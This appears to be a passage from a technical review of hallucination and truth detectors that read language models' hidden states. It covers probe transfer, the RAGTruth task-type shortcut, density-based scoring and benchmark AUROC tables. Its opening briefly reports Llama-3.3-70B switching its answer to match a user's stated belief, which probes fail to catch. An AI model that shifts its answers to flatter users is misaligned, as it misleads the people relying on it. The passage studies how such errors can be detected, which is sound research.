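Truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed almost completely when the model changed its original answer to match the user's stated belief, with AUROCs around 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a general direction existed, but training on one kind of truth did not find it.

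The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts at layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem, although the early probes had performed just as well as them on the training task.

### The RAGTruth shortcut

Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason, by recognising the type of task rather than the unsupported content. RAGTruth contains equal numbers of question-answering, summarisation and data-to-text tasks, and the data-to-text prompts contain structured data in JSON format. About 82 percent of Llama-2-7B-chat's data-to-text answers in the test set contained unsupported content, compared with 35 percent for question answering and 34 percent for summarisation.

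*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* tests a rule that flags every data-to-text answer. The rule catches 54 percent of the bad answers and flags 12 percent of the good ones, so its AUROC is (0.54 + 0.88)/2, or 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector based on the model's internal states, scored 0.73 overall, but within individual tasks it scored 0.40 on data-to-text, 0.64 on question answering and 0.58 on summaries.

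A linear probe recognised the JSON prompts perfectly from the last token's hidden state, so any detector trained on these states could learn the shortcut. When the team trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, their AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55.

Later results are more favourable, though still uneven. The probes of Rathmayr and colleagues reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88 within the three RAGTruth tasks, so they did more than recognise the task. Their best AUROC was 0.894 with the tasks pooled and 0.859 averaged over tasks. Comparing only answers of similar length lowered the pooled figure to 0.881. On HaluEval, without further training, the probes reached 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries.

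The balanced probes of Bhandari and colleagues, trained only on TriviaQA, scored 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. They beat conventional probes for correct and incorrect answers in five of six comparisons, but the two kinds of probe also used different tokens, so the labelling scheme may not account for the whole improvement. The PopQA results are also harder to interpret because models often asked for clarification, which the automatic grader marked as wrong.

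Compression reduced the probe's performance more on questions about obscure subjects. When Bhandari and colleagues kept 32 directions of Gemma-2 2B's hidden states, the probe retained 82 percent of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA but only 26 percent on PopQA. Choosing a flow's compression using common questions could therefore discard information needed for rare ones.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a classifier on HaluBench using how hidden states change between layers, and it transferred poorly. It scored 0.80 on HaluBench but 0.48 to 0.60 on their five other datasets.

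### Does a density avoid the shortcut?

A density fitted without error labels can give answers with JSON prompts a different range of scores, even though it cannot learn that these prompts tend to produce errors. This difference affects the AUROC because error rates in the dataset vary by task. In the RAGTruth example, even with random rankings within each task, the AUROC would be 0.71 if all data-to-text answers had lower densities than the others, and 0.29 if they all had higher densities.

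Choosing only true answers for the reference set introduces the correlation. Data-to-text answers make up a third of the test set but only 12 percent of its true answers. A rare cluster can still be dense, so the direction of the shortcut is hard to predict.

A shift in the data can also reverse a density's ranking of true and false answers while leaving a linear probe's ranking intact. In the earlier Gaussian example, suppose a new dataset moves every state by −10 along the direction that separates true from false. True answers now have a mean of −10 along that direction, and false answers a mean of −5. The false answers are closer to the old reference mean, so the density's AUROC falls from 0.58 to about 0.28. A linear probe along the same direction would keep its AUROC of 0.9998, although its threshold would need adjusting.

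A flow conditioned on the prompt could remove such a shift if its reference set contained similar prompts. Measuring AUROC separately for each task and length range would show whether the flow detected errors or only the type of answer.

No benchmark has yet tested a flow in this way, but *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested other detectors that work without human labels. It compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using freshly generated answers from four language models. The label-free detectors include HaloScope; EigenScore, which measures how widely hidden states spread across several sampled answers; CCS, which looks for a direction that gives opposite scores to contrasting statements; and MIND, which trains a classifier. The benchmark also includes SAPLMA, which is supervised. The table gives AUROCs for two of the four language models, with question answering averaged over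 eight datasets.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, questions | Llama-3.1-8B, RAGTruth | Qwen3-14B, questions | Qwen3-14B, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.708 | 0.672 | 0.738 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.780 | 0.740 | 0.764 |
| MIND | 0.775 | 0.652 | 0.783 | 0.837 |
| HaloScope | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 | 0.575 |
| EigenScore | 0.620 | 0.565 | 0.598 | 0.531 |
| CCS | 0.555 | 0.544 | 0.617 | 0.575 |

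HaloScope, EigenScore and CCS did worse than perplexity on both kinds of task with all four models. MIND beat perplexity on questions with all four models, so good detection is possible without human labels. But MIND is a classifier, so its success provides little evidence about density. The training and test answers also came from the same dataset, so these tests do not measure transfer.

Results on RAGTruth vary widely between experiments. SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.78 across the four models in *OpenHalDet*, but 0.46 with Llama-3.3-70B in the study by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, where MIND scored 0.51. That study used only 500 RAGTruth answers, while *OpenHalDet* reports one pooled figure, which the task shortcut may have raised. The smaller study's text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all detectors, but its table lists 0.78 for the detector based on variation between samples and 0.39 for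 another. A flow's result on RAGTruth would be hard to interpret unless the experiment also tested perplexity, a linear probe and the simple task rule on the same answers.
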